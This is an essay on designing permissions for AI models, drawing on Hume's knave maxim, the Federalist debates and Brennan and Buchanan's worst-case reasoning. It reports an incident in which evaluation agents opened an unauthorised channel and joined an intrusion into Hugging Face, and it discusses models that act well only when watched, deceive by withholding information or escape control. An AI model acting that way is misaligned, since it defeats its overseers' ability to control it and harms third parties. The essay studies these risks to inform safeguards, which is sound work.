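# Designing AI permissions for knaves: Hume's constitutional maxim applied to models, labs and users

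## What Hume's maxim says

The knave principle is the rule that institutions should be designed as if everyone who will hold power under them pursues only private interest, whether or not they do. Its best-known statement comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who defended it in a 1741 essay on the British Parliament. Hume had ministers and members of the House of Commons in mind. Anyone who decides what an AI system may do now faces the same choice of whether to set permissions for the model they expect to have and the people they expect to direct it, or for the worst model and the worst people that might turn up.

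A deployment permission is a rule on who may use a model, for what, and what the model may reach or do by itself. Many chatbot users have already set one. For instance, someone who connects an email account to ChatGPT may find a short menu of settings, explained in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT needs approval before it reads a message or changes anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but not send. A looser setting allows actions that count as low-risk, and "Allow all actions", which OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk, removes the approval prompts. Sending an email is one of OpenAI's examples of an action that may need extra review. A user who trusts the model will find the prompts a nuisance, but one who imagines it forwarding a bank statement to a stranger will put up with them.

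An officeholder here is any person, company, government or AI model that holds a power under an institution's rules. An operator is the person or body that directs a model, such as a customer, a lab's leadership or a government. American law has so far leaned against counting models as officeholders. The Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of the law on acting for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The legal scholar Noam Kolt disputes this view, and his *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, as actors rather than tools.

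For Hume's purposes, discretion matters more than legal status. In the published version of the article, Kolt (2026) quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, on how a person who is delegated power can always use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. For example, a model that is allowed to send email to arrange a lunch can also send emails about other things.

### The argument of the essay

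In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume credits the maxim to "political writers" and then adopts it. The maxim is that whoever designs the checks and controls of a constitution should assume every man is a knave who acts only from private interest. In the next sentence, which people who quote the maxim often leave out, Hume adds that the designer must govern the knave through that interest and so make him serve the public despite his avarice and ambition. Otherwise citizens can rely only on the good will of their rulers, which Hume calls "no security at all".

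He also admits that it is odd for the maxim to be "true in politics" but "false in fact", since not everyone is a knave. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, the legal theorist Adrian Vermeule therefore reads it as a presumption for designers rather than a description of people. Later writers built a formal case for that presumption from the harm that bad officeholders can do. Hume's own reasons are plainer and concern groups.

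The first is about honour. A man who cheats on his own account loses the good opinion of people he cares about, and that restrains most men. Inside a party the restraint mostly disappears, because his colleagues will approve of whatever helps the party and he "soon learns to despise the clamours of adversaries". Hume thinks people will go further for a party than for themselves, so the knave of the maxim need not be selfish and may well be a decent person with loyal friends. *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) restates the point in terms of who bears the loss of reputation. Someone who cheats in a private bargain bears all of it, because the victim knows who cheated, while someone who misbehaves in a party of n members bears only about 1/n, because the loss is spread across the whole party.

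Hume's other reason is that an assembly decides by majority, so if only a majority act from self-interest, the whole body acts as though it had no public-spirited member. The House of Commons had 558 seats in his day, so with every member present, 280 self-interested members would decide any vote, even if the other 278 were honest.

Hume adds in passing that self-interest will *always* move the majority. He offers no argument for this, and it is hard to reconcile with his admission that the maxim is false in fact. Presumably his point about honour is meant to supply the argument, since men who would behave well alone vote with their party. But that argument covers bodies of people who vote. A single officeholder does not act as part of a majority, so extending the maxim to one minister, or one model, requires a further reason.

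At the end of the essay, Hume observes that the Crown's power sits in one person, and that kings and ministers differ in ambition, capacity and courage, so a power "too great in one hand, may become too little in another". Anyone who sets a permission for one model and keeps it for the model's successor faces a similar difficulty.

### Why the Commons did not take everything

Hume proposes a test for any plan of government that divides power among several bodies. The test is whether the division makes each body's separate interest align with the public's. If it does, he calls the government "wise and happy". If nothing checks or directs the separate interests, he expects faction, disorder and tyranny.

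Britain seemed to fail Hume's test. Only the Commons could grant money, and the Crown needed immense sums to exercise its executive power. The Commons could therefore attach conditions to every grant, choose moments when a refusal would hurt the government without helping a foreign enemy, and strip the Crown of its powers one after another. The royal veto was no obstacle, since the king's assent had become "little better than a form", and the Lords could not hold out for long without the Crown's support. Hume says Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted that a body in this position would take over the rest of the government, but the Commons had not done so.

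Hume's explanation is that the members' private interests held back the interest of the house. The Crown had a great many offices to give away, and a member who hoped for one stood to lose if the Commons crushed the Crown. Enough members felt this to keep the old balance. The country party, the opposition of the day, denounced the arrangement as corruption and dependence. Hume answers that the name does not matter, because some influence of this kind is inherent in mixed government, and that the opposition should have asked how much of it was safe. In a note to the essay, he defends only the influence that comes from the offices and honours at the Crown's disposal, and calls taking a private bribe "always infamous".

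Farrant and Paganelli read this as a second-best argument. The best outcome would be a Parliament without self-interest, but human nature makes that impossible. Removing only some of the vice may do harm, because one vice can hold another in check. In Parliament, each member's desire for office counteracts the whole house's desire for power, so if the Crown lost its patronage and the Commons kept its ambition, the Commons would take over. Farrant and Paganelli cite a later essay in which Hume says that a magistrate often "can only cure one vice by another".

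The second-best reading fits the essay well, but their stronger claim, that Hume relies on knavery alone at every level, fits it less well. Hume says the Crown prevails through the offices it can give out "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". So although the maxim sets out what a constitution should be able to survive, his account of the British one includes votes from honest members as well as votes secured by patronage. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, goes further and doubts that the famous sentence represents Hume's views on either human nature or the proper assumptions for politics.

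### Precaution and harnessing interest

The maxim contains two pieces of advice, and a designer can follow either without the other. The first is precaution, which means limiting the harm a bad officeholder could do. The second is harnessing interest, which means arranging rewards and rivalries so that even a selfish officeholder serves the public. Hume's example of the House of Commons is almost entirely about harnessing interest. By his account, the house could have had as much power as it demanded, and only its members' hopes of office stopped it from demanding more. The "Always ask" setting on an email account is entirely precaution, since it stops the model from acting until someone agrees and offers it no reward for behaving well.

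Precaution needs limits that hold when the officeholder pushes against them. With such limits, the designer can know very little about the officeholder's motives. The economist James Buchanan, who did much to revive worst-case thinking about government, once asked his colleague Richard Musgrave whether he would want a muzzle on a pet tiger. By Buchanan's telling, Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass. The joke fairly illustrates a drawback of precaution, since a muzzle also stops useful bites.

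Farrant and Paganelli object instead that constitutional rules work only if somebody enforces them, whereas muzzles, fences and railings, once in place, physically restrain an animal whatever it wants. They quote Gordon Tullock's remark that "whatever enforces them is itself unbounded". James Madison later faced the same difficulty when he worked on the American Constitution.

Deployment permissions can resemble either fences or constitutional rules. A model with no connection to an email account cannot send email from it, which is fairly close to a fence, though a person or company still decides whether the connection stays off. A contract term forbidding a customer to use a model for some purpose is much closer to a constitutional rule, because it restrains the customer only if the lab can find out about a breach and is willing to act on it.

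Harnessing also requires that the officeholder have interests the designer knows, and that rewards be able to reach them. Hume's members of Parliament met both conditions. They wanted offices and honours, the king had plenty to give, and a member who earned one would be around to enjoy it. Most operators meet them too. Companies want revenue and officials want to keep their posts, so fines, contracts and elections can influence them.

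Neither condition is safe to assume for models. Human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, but Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that people can duplicate an AI agent, swap it for another or change how it is set up, and that it may not react to rewards and penalties as a person would. Törnberg concludes that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations behind the agents. Paying a model is also difficult. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which imagines corporations run by AI agents, notes that an AI "employee" would have no legal identity for holding money. Wider permissions might serve as a reward instead, but only for a model that wants them.

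Rivalry, the other tool of harnessing, depends on the rivals having different interests. The Commons checked itself because its hundreds of members each had their own career to look after. Törnberg warns that agents that look separate may share one underlying model and its systematic errors. A thousand copies of one model may resemble Hume's king, a single person, more than his Commons.

AI agents can also form something like a party. According to Törnberg, in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for information about the evaluation. The account mentions no incentive for an agent to break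 ranks, such as the Crown's offices gave members of Parliament. The case shows that having many agents is not enough to keep them in check, but it does not prove that rivalry among agents must fail, since nobody had set up any rivalry.

### The sensible knave

Hume returned to the knave ten years after the essay, in the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he asked whether self-interest gives everyone a reason to be virtuous. He thinks it does, with one possible exception. In matters of justice, which for Hume means chiefly property and promises, a "sensible" (prudent) knave may judge that a particular dishonest act will add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably harming society. The knave accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, and he follows the rule but "takes advantage of all the exceptions". Tasset (2018), in *Instituciones, evolución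 y delincuencia racional*, calls him a rational delinquent, who enjoys everything institutions provide because other people keep the rules.

Hume concedes that a man who feels no reluctance at villainy will be hard to answer. He offers everyone else the pleasures of a clear conscience and the sight of knaves ruining themselves. These knaves plan to cheat "with moderation and secrecy", but they give in to a tempting incident and permanently lose their reputations. Neither point helps a designer much, because a clear conscience appeals to people who are already honest, and temptation ruins only the knaves who misjudge it.

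A sensible knave breaks a rule only when it pays and nobody will notice, so someone deciding what permissions to grant learns nothing by watching him. Suppose a designer believes that one candidate in ten is a sensible knave, and watches one candidate complete a thousand tasks without a fault. An honest candidate and a sensible knave who knew he was being watched would both be certain to produce that record, so the chance that this candidate is a knave is still one in ten.

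Passing a test is evidence of honesty only if the candidate cannot tell the test from a real situation. If a knave would misbehave in half of such tests, independently each time, and an honest candidate never would, then five clean results lower the chance that the candidate is a knave from one in ten to about one in 290.

This makes it risky to widen permissions as trust grows. A sensible knave will behave perfectly while his permissions are narrow, because there is little to steal, and will then be given wide ones along with everyone else. The AI-run corporations in *How to Count AIs* are exposed to this problem, since the agent in charge starts a newcomer on narrow permissions, such as looking up the price of a car to the airport, and widens them as it becomes more confident that they share goals. Founders of ordinary companies treat new partners in much the same way. Screening, or choosing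 trustworthy officeholders in advance, has a similar weakness because, as Brennan says, egoists have every reason to pose as public-spirited to get the job. Kolt adds that even afterwards it may be hard to tell whether an AI agent did its work well and ethically, and that such systems can already deceive people, sometimes by strategically withholding information.

Tasset concludes that morality makes large-scale cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, so institutions have to add punishments and systems of control until knavery no longer benefits the knave. Punishment requires that someone eventually discovers the knavery and that the penalty falls on somebody. Hume's exposed knave forfeits "all future trust and confidence with mankind", which is a heavy loss for a man with one name and one life, but a lab can withdraw a model that misbehaves and release another under a new name. However,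 a bad act by one copy of a model is evidence about all the others, whereas a stranger's slip would not expose Hume's knave. The strength of that evidence is unclear because, as *How to Count AIs* points out, a copy with a different initial prompt might have very different goals.

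## The American Constitution as a design for knaves

In 1787 and 1788, Americans argued over whether to give a new national government the power to tax, borrow and raise armies. This debate was the first full test of Hume's maxim. A convention in Philadelphia had drafted the Constitution, and each state had to accept or reject it. Its supporters, the Federalists, made their best-known case in *The Federalist*, 85 essays by Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay under the shared name Publius. Their opponents, the Antifederalists, wanted tighter limits on the new government. Both sides expected some future officeholders to be knaves, but they disagreed about how much that should count against giving anyone power.

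### From Hume to Hamilton and Madison

Hamilton quoted Hume's maxim years before the Constitution was written. In *The Farmer Refuted* (1775), he used Hume's essay to support his argument that Parliament had no right to govern the colonies. The quotation runs to two paragraphs in the Online Library of Liberty's text and includes the advice to govern the knave through his interest.

Before quoting Hume, Hamilton listed what kept a member of Parliament honest towards British voters. The member wanted their favour at the next election, he and his children had to live under the laws he passed, and the voters could replace him after a few years. Hamilton thought these ties had mostly been enough. But none of them protected Americans, who had no vote and whose taxes would lighten the burden on the member's own constituents. Even if the members were no worse than other men, Americans could rely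 only on "the wisdom and justice of another". People affected by an AI model's actions who are neither its operator nor its operator's customers are in a similar position.

Hume's influence on Madison is harder to document. According to the National Constitution Center's introduction to Hume's *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*, Hume was the fourth most-cited secular author in America between 1760 and 1800, but Madison called him a "bungling lawgiver". Madison does not name him in *Federalist 51*, which explains the Constitution's checks, but the plan in that essay contains both halves of Hume's maxim. Madison describes the plan as a policy of supplying "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives".

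### The strict position

The strictest version of the maxim came from a New York Antifederalist who signed as Brutus. The introduction to *Brutus 1* gives the usual view that he was Robert Yates, a delegate to the Philadelphia convention. However, an edition of the writings of Melancton Smith, a New York merchant and formidable opponent of Hamilton, includes the Brutus essays among his.

Brutus, in *Brutus 8* (January 1788), takes it as an axiom that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would injure the people if done. Vermeule points out that the axiom applies however unlikely the injury is. Taken literally, it forbids almost every power. James Iredell, an early Supreme Court justice, later observed that a legislature with the power to tax might impose a tax of nineteen shillings in the pound, or 95%, yet nobody concludes that legislatures should not tax.

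Brutus did not keep to the axiom. His next sentence gives a milder rule, that a power which usually does harm and seldom does good should, if granted at all, be restricted to prevent the harm. Earlier in the essay he worries that Congress could borrow more than the country could ever repay, yet he would let it borrow if two-thirds of the members agreed. He was sure they would agree whenever, and only when, the need was indispensable, which places a lot of trust in members who might be knaves.

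Brutus also answered those who trusted the officeholders of the day. He quoted a speech to the House of Commons by a Mr Pulteney, who had a good opinion of many army officers and did not believe they would help to enslave the country. But Pulteney said they could all lose their posts in a moment, and the government could put "proper tools of power" in their place. The same applies to a lab whose present managers are trustworthy, since its customers have no say over who replaces them.

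Smith thought Congress would eventually become corrupt, and Vermeule quotes him as saying that it was wise to multiply checks beyond what present conditions required. But he did not think everyone was a knave. According to Teaching American History's *Elliot's Debates*, he told the New York convention on 21 June 1788 that he hoped the saying that every man has his price was not wholly true.

Smith worried that Congress would be too small. The first Congress would have 65 representatives and 26 senators. A bare majority of those 91, or 46 members, could do business, and 24 of those 46 could carry any vote, so anyone with lucrative offices to give away would need to win over only 24 people. (Counting each house separately, as the Constitution does, makes it 25.) Hume had defended this kind of influence in Britain, whereas Smith wanted a legislature too large for it to work.

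Hamilton answered that the existing system was worse. Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then bound the states together, the most important measures needed the approval of nine states, which as few as eighteen delegates could give. If only nine states were present, a foreign enemy could also block a measure by winning over a single delegate and so dividing his state's vote. Brutus had praised the nine-state rule as a restraint on borrowing. Although the rule makes it harder for knaves to pass a bad measure, it also makes it easier for one knave to block a good one.

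On 25 June, Smith supported an amendment that would make senators ineligible for a time after six years and let state legislatures recall them. He accepted that any government must give important powers to a few people, and he wanted "suitable checks" for that reason. He answered the objection that recall would leave senators without firmness by saying that the legislatures would probably use it too seldom.

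In the University of Chicago Press extracts on *Article 1, Section 3, Clauses 1 and 2*, a speaker the day before had called recall an excellent check under the Articles, while admitting that no state had ever used it. The threat of recall may have kept delegates honest, but recall would also have gone unused if the states had paid no attention to what their delegates did.

### Parchment barriers and rival ambitions

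In *Federalist 48*, Madison argued from the states' experience that it was not enough to mark the boundaries of each branch of government in a constitution and trust to "these parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution barred the legislature from executive and judicial business, but the legislature had interfered in both anyway. Pennsylvania's assembly had broken its state's constitution in similar ways.

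A parchment barrier is a written limit that nobody has both the power and the motive to enforce. Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* describes this as a commitment problem. Nobody outside a society can make it keep its constitution, so somebody inside must have a reason to enforce it.

In *Federalist 51*, Madison tries to give officeholders that reason, beginning with how they are appointed. Each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little part as possible in choosing the members of the others. Ideally the people would choose them all, through separate channels. Madison makes an exception for judges, because the work needs special qualifications and because judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. Pay must be independent too, since a judge whose salary Congress could cut would be independent in name only. A lab that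 trains both a model and the model that monitors it has not made the monitor's appointment independent in this way.

An independent branch may still be unable to defend itself, so each one also needs constitutional means to resist the others, such as the president's veto. Officeholders must also want to use those means, so Madison makes ambition counteract ambition by connecting "the interest of the man" with the powers of the office. Suppose Congress passes a bill that lets it fill posts the president now fills. Even a president who cares nothing for the Constitution has a selfish reason to veto the bill, because it would leave the president with fewer favours to hand out.

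In a republic, the legislature is the strongest branch, so Madison wanted to split it into two houses, elected in different ways, and strengthen the executive. He doubted that the president should have an absolute veto, since a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. The Constitution gives the president a veto that two-thirds of each house can override.

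Madison, like Hume, relies on politicians' self-interest, but he uses it to opposite effect. In Hume's account, members' hopes of royal office restrained the House of Commons. Madison wants each officeholder's ambition to lead him to defend his own institution, and the Constitution accordingly forbids members of Congress to hold executive office at the same time.

Hume's essay already explains a weakness in Madison's version. If people will do more for a party than for themselves, a president and a congressional majority from the same party may have little wish to resist each other. Madison also relied on elections, which he called the primary control on government. He called the internal checks "auxiliary precautions", and he expected the state and national governments to watch each other.

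### How much the framers trusted officeholders

The Federalists did not assume that everyone was a knave. In *Federalist 55*, Madison defended a House of only 65 members. He wrote that people are depraved enough to require some distrust but also have qualities that justify some confidence, and that republican government depends on those qualities more than any other form does. In *Federalist 76*, Hamilton considered whether a president could buy the Senate's consent to appointments. He thought that assuming "universal venality" was almost as great an error as assuming universal honesty. He argued that delegating power at all implies that some people have enough virtue and honour to be trusted with it.

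These passages are more consistent with *Federalist 51* than they may seem. The checks it describes should hold when some officeholders are knaves, and often even when knaves outnumber the honest ones. But if the president could bribe every senator, the Senate would not check the president at all. The framers planned for many knaves, and relied on it being unlikely that one buyer could bribe them all at once.

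Madison replied to the strict position most directly in *Federalist 41*. He wrote that any power to do good "involves a discretion which may be misapplied and abused", so listing possible abuses is not enough to show that a power should be withheld. Vermeule concludes that the best amount of political abuse is greater than zero. Hamilton said much the same in the New York debate on 21 June, when he complained that reasoning from possibilities alone would make people withdraw all confidence from their fellow citizens. Governor George Clinton, an Antifederalist, answered that trying to make a government safe does not show that a man wants no government. That seems a fair reply to Hamilton, though Hamilton's complaint could fairly be made against Brutus's axiom.

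### The dispute over standing armies

The argument was sharpest over standing armies, the professional forces a government keeps in peacetime. The Constitution would let Congress raise them. Antifederalists feared that rulers would use an army to seize power, or that a popular general would seize it for himself. Vermeule reports that the tenth Brutus essay proposed banning peacetime armies, except for small garrisons at arsenals and on the borders, or under an imminent threat of invasion.

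The convention had chosen a milder limit, which bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Vermeule sorts the arguments against constitutional precautions into four groups, and at least three of them appear in the dispute over the army.

Another objection to a precaution is that it will not work. Hamilton made this objection in *Federalist 25* against a ban on standing armies in peacetime. If the exceptions were read loosely, the government could raise troops against a feared danger and keep them as long as it claimed the danger lasted. If the ban was read strictly, the government would break it as soon as a real danger appeared. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had recently raised troops in peacetime to deal with disorder at home, although Pennsylvania's declaration of rights condemned standing armies. Hamilton added that each necessary breach makes a later, unnecessary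 one easier.

Vermeule uses the term "jeopardy" for the objection that a precaution reduces one risk but increases a different one. Hamilton gave the example of invasion, arguing that a country that could not raise troops until an enemy threatened it would be a "naked and defenseless prey". Vermeule considers jeopardy the main argument of *The Federalist* as a whole, since the essays repeatedly compare the dangers of the new government with the disorder and weakness of the old one.

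Something similar may have moved Smith. By late July 1788, ten other states had ratified, enough to put the Constitution into effect, so New York would have been left outside the union if it refused. According to the introduction to *Melancton Smith's Speech in the New York Convention*, he broke with his allies on 23 July to support ratification, while still seeking amendments. The Historical Society of the New York Courts (2026) gives him much of the credit for New York's ratification.

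In cases of perversity, a precaution increases the risk it was meant to reduce. Hamilton argued in *Federalist 8* that if fear of a national army led people to reject the Constitution, the states would become rivals and each would raise an army against its neighbours. Their executives would grow stronger, until America had the "engines of despotism" of the old world. This argument is more speculative than the one about invasion, because it depends on the union collapsing and the states then behaving like European powers.

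Vermeule also sees perversity in a modern proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman that Congress should need larger and larger majorities to renew a president's emergency powers. Vermeule replies that legislators may then grant the powers more freely at the start, because they expect the powers to run out.

The remaining objection is that precautions are unnecessary if someone can correct an abuse after it happens. Vermeule's main example is taxation. In 1819, Chief Justice John Marshall protected federal bodies from all state taxes because a power to tax could become a power to destroy. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied in 1928 that the power to tax was not a power to destroy "while this Court sits", since judges could strike down the destructive taxes and leave the rest.

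This objection is much weaker in the case of armies, because an army that does harm may also remove whoever was supposed to correct it. Pulteney warned that if Parliament ever offended the army's favourite general, "the army will dismiss the parliament". Brutus wrote more generally, in *Brutus, Letter One (Abridged)*, that people who give up power can seldom get it back except by force. Similarly, a lab can withdraw a permission after a model misuses it only if the model has not used that permission to escape the lab's control.

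The two-year limit avoids most of these objections. It lets Congress keep an army for as long as one is needed, and it does not depend on anyone noticing an abuse, because the money stops unless Congress votes for more. It also has people to enforce it, because soldiers expect pay and each newly elected House has its own reasons to keep control of the money. But it does little against a Congress that wants a large army and keeps renewing the funds, as Congresses have done for generations. Ackerman's critics could also say that an expiry date makes the first vote easier.

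Vermeule notes that standing armies did not become a regular part of the federal government until after the Civil War, and suggests that the Antifederalists' proposed ban was therefore unnecessary. That is some evidence against them, but perhaps not much, because the country had few powerful neighbours, and the suspicion of armies that the Antifederalists did much to spread may have kept the army small.

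### Weighing every risk

From these objections, Vermeule concludes that designers should weigh all the risks of acting and of not acting, and take only the precautions that do more good than harm. He calls this the "mature position", a phrase from the economist Albert Hirschman. He finds the same view in *Federalist 41* and in Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1833 that it was better to check the undue use of power over armies than to withhold that power.

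Vermeule borrows a formula for this from the study of risk regulation. The designer should maximise ΔTR − ΔCR, where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks. Suppose that a ban on peacetime armies would lower the chance of a military takeover from 3% to 1% and raise the chance of foreign conquest from 2% to 5%, and that the two disasters are equally bad. The ban removes two percentage points of risk and adds three, so it does more harm than good. If it raised the chance of conquest only to 3%, it would be worth having. Brutus's axiom would give the same answer in both cases.

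When two choices could end equally badly, the better choice depends on how likely each bad outcome is. In Investigating U.S. History's *The Debates in the Convention of the State of New York*, the Antifederalist John Lansing argues that New Yorkers should not risk their civil liberty out of fear of disunion, because the most conquest could do is put them under rulers they had not chosen. But if a bad constitution would be about as bad as a foreign conquest, New Yorkers could choose between the two risks only by judging which was more likely.

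Defenders of precaution can accept that an ideal designer would weigh everything but reply, more practically, that real decision makers are biased. They may be too optimistic about disasters, give too little weight to harms that are hard to measure, or listen too much to interest groups. A fixed rule that leans towards caution could correct for this. Some lawyers defend strict rules on free speech in the same way. They argue that frightened judges will weigh things badly in a crisis.

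Vermeule answers that biases occur on both sides. Someone who is too optimistic about doing without a precaution may be just as optimistic about the precaution itself. Other biases favour too much caution, as when people who have just lived through a vivid abuse of power write a constitution against that abuse and forget everything else. He allows that a cautious rule might still be best in some area, but thinks its defenders must first examine the biases in both directions.

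This answer shows that the argument from bias is not decisive by itself, but it does not show that the biases cancel out. They seem least likely to cancel out when the people who set a limit also gain from loosening it. Smith made this point about Congress on 21 June, when Hamilton assured the convention that the House would grow with the population. Smith doubted it because every new member would dilute the power of the existing ones. He wanted the Constitution to fix the number instead. A company that earns more when customers let its models do more has a similar conflict of interest when it weighs the risks.

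Vermeule admits that the mature position can look banal, since few people object in principle to weighing all the risks. He thinks it is mainly useful for ruling out arguments that consider only one danger. It does not settle who should weigh the risks, which he says depends on the motives and knowledge of the officials in each institution.

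## When it pays to plan for the worst officeholder

To weigh the risks of granting a power, a designer has to assume something about how officeholders will use it. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) argue that designers who assume average conduct will impose too few constraints, even if their estimate of that average is perfect.

Buchanan and his fellow economist Geoffrey Brennan had earlier modelled governments as trying to raise as much revenue as possible, and one critic found "fascist" overtones in their cynicism. They replied in the book's fourth chapter, *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. The chapter defends using *Homo economicus*, the self-interested maximiser of economics textbooks and roughly Hume's knave, as a "useful fiction". Wendt (2026) points out in *The Conduct of Politics* that they readily admitted that people in every kind of institution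 sometimes act unselfishly.

### The builder's contract

Suppose A wants a house built and has to pay the builder a large sum in advance. A asks about the reputations of several builders, rules out any who seem likely to default, and chooses B. A may still hire a lawyer to draw up a contract, and the lawyer will treat B as a rogue who would defraud A given the chance. A may think this is a poor description of B, but the lawyer has to plan for B defaulting because that is what the contract is for.

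Brennan and Buchanan apply the same reasoning to Adam Smith's butcher, who sells people their supper for his own profit. He may also be fond of his customers, but to learn whether a market would feed people without such fondness, we have to imagine a butcher who has none. Assuming that people are naturally cooperative would be "removing the whole problem by assumption".

This explains what a designer should test a rule against, but not how strict the rule should be. Brennan and Buchanan accept that a contract may not be worth its cost, and that rules designed for selfish people matter less where people are mostly unselfish. Few people would pay a lawyer to write a contract before lending a neighbour a ladder. Likewise, someone deciding whether an AI agent may delete files should imagine an agent that deletes the wrong ones, but could still allow deletion if the files are backed up.

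### Why average conduct misleads

Strict rules also stop honest officeholders from doing useful things. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a balanced-budget amendment to the US Constitution, which was much discussed in the early 1980s. It might have restrained politicians who ran deficits for their own ends, but it might also have stopped far-sighted ones from steadying the economy. The proportion of honest politicians therefore matters. Brennan and Buchanan concede that assuming self-interest "is not innocent", since it favours giving politicians less discretion.

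They defend the assumption with an argument they call "quasi-risk aversion", which does not require the designer to dislike risk. If harm grows faster than misconduct, someone who behaves worse than average adds more harm than someone who behaves better by the same amount prevents. A designer who estimates harm from people's average conduct will therefore underestimate it.

In their monopoly example, half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price, and the other half are public-spirited and charge the competitive price. The best single prediction of a monopolist's price is halfway between the two. But the loss to society grows with the square of the output withheld, because a monopolist who raises the price further loses more sales, and the extra sales lost are ones buyers valued more.

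For instance, suppose the profit-maximiser sells 10 fewer units than a competitive market would, at a price $10 higher. With a straight demand curve, the loss is a triangle with an area of ½ × 10 × 10, or $50. The public-spirited monopolist causes no loss, so the average loss across the two is $25. But a monopolist who behaved in the average way would withhold 5 units and charge $5 more, causing a loss of only $12.50. An official who planned for the average monopolist would underestimate the average loss by half.

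The official would get the right answer by imagining a single monopolist who withholds about 7.1 units, or 71% of the way from the best case to the worst. Brennan and Buchanan therefore claim only that the right assumption is somewhat closer to the worst case than average conduct is. That is weaker than Hume's maxim, and the difference grows as knaves become rarer. If only one monopolist in a hundred maximised profit, the right assumption would be 10% of the way to the worst case, compared with 1% for average conduct.

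### How much authority to grant

A small model, the author's own and purely illustrative, turns this into a decision about permissions. Someone requests authority, and the designer grants a share of it, d, between 0 and 1. A good officeholder produces a benefit of b × d. A knave causes harm of h × d², so doubling the authority quadruples the harm. If the chance of a knave is p, the expected value of the grant is

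(1 − p)bd − phd²

The designer should raise d until a little more authority would add as much expected harm as expected benefit. That happens at

d* = (1 − p)b / (2ph)

with a ceiling of 1. Suppose that b is 1 and h is 100, so that a knave with full authority does a hundred times as much harm as a good officeholder does good.

| Chance of a knave | Best share, d* | Expected value at d* | Expected value of full authority | Share under maximin |
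|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.495 | 0.245 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.045 | 0.020 | −9.1 | 0 |

Planning for average conduct fails here in the way Brennan and Buchanan describe. If 1% of officeholders are knaves who abuse all their power, officeholders abuse 1% of their power on average. A designer who assumed that everyone abuses 1% would estimate the harm from full authority at 100 × 0.01², or 0.01, and would grant it. The expected harm is actually 0.01 × 100, or 1, which slightly exceeds the expected benefit of 0.99.

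Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however likely that outcome is. The worst outcome of any grant is that a knave gets it, so maximin sets the grant at 0 whenever p is above 0, whether knaves are one in ten or one in a billion. Farrant and Paganelli connect worst-case thinking about government with this rule, and quote Brennan and Buchanan's remark that constitutional norms may be acceptable "as embodying a minimax strategy" (minimax is the same idea expressed in losses). But their argument from average conduct does not require so strict a rule.

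Farrant and Paganelli also describe the more moderate goal of limiting what society loses if officeholders turn out to be bad. A designer can do that without refusing all authority. In the model, a knave with a 0.045 share of authority can do only about 0.2 in harm, compared with 100 under full authority.

Maximin also gives 0 here only because the model treats refusal as harmless. If an AI system could help to stop an epidemic, refusing to let anyone use it might end in disaster too. The comparison would then be between two disasters, and maximin might favour granting the authority. Hamilton made the same kind of argument when he warned about a country with no army.

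A better argument for maximin is that p may be unknown. A designer may be unsure whether the chance that a new AI model is a knave is 1% or 10%. If the two are equally likely, the designer can use their average, 5.5%, for which the best share is 0.086. That is much less than 0.27, the midpoint of the best shares for 1% and 10%, because granting too much can do far more harm than granting too little. Granting 0.495, the best share for 1%, gives an expected loss of about 2 if the chance is really 10%, while granting 0.045, the best share for 10%, forgoes a gain of only about 0.2 if the chance is really 1%. Uncertainty about p is therefore a reason to grant less, but not to grant nothing.

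These results depend on the assumption that harm grows with the square of authority. That is plausible when powers become more dangerous in combination. For example, an agent can leak a bank statement from a mailbox only if it can both read the mailbox and send messages.

If harm is instead proportional to authority, average conduct is a good guide and granting partial authority has no advantage. With the same numbers, the designer should grant full authority if knaves are rarer than one in 101 and none if they are more common. Some harm grows more slowly than authority. For example, if the first email an agent opens contains a master password, cutting its access from a thousand emails to a hundred does little to reduce the harm.

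Irreversible harm strengthens the case for precaution. Suppose a knave with more than 0.3 of the authority could also do permanent damage worth 10,000. At a 1% chance of a knave, exceeding 0.3 adds 100 to the expected harm and less than 1 to the expected benefit, so the best share falls from 0.495 to 0.3. Going above 0.3 becomes worthwhile only if knaves are rarer than about one in 14,000. Farrant and Paganelli quote a remark from Brennan and Buchanan's earlier work that we can justify railings on a cliff without predicting that every child will fall off.

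Cutting back permissions after a mistake also can't undo permanent damage, and small risks add up. A 1% chance of disaster each year becomes about a 40% chance of at least one disaster over fifty years.

### Which defences survive

In *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, Kogelmann (2015) concludes that every existing argument for using *Homo economicus* in constitutional design fails, and that nobody is justified in using the model until someone finds a better argument. Kogelmann names the symmetry, enterprise, increasing costs and crowding out arguments. All four seem to correspond to arguments in Brennan and Buchanan's chapter, and some are weaker than others.

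The symmetry argument is that economists should not assume people are selfish in markets but public-spirited in politics. If they do, a comparison of the two will mix up the effects of different rules with the effects of different assumptions about people. Brennan and Buchanan admit that this does not show which assumption is right, only that it should be the same everywhere. Even the case for using the same assumption is doubtful. Kirchgässner (2014), in *The role of homo oeconomicus in the political economy of James Buchanan*, reports that Buchanan acknowledged that people might care more about others in politics than in markets, while Hume thought them less honest in politics.

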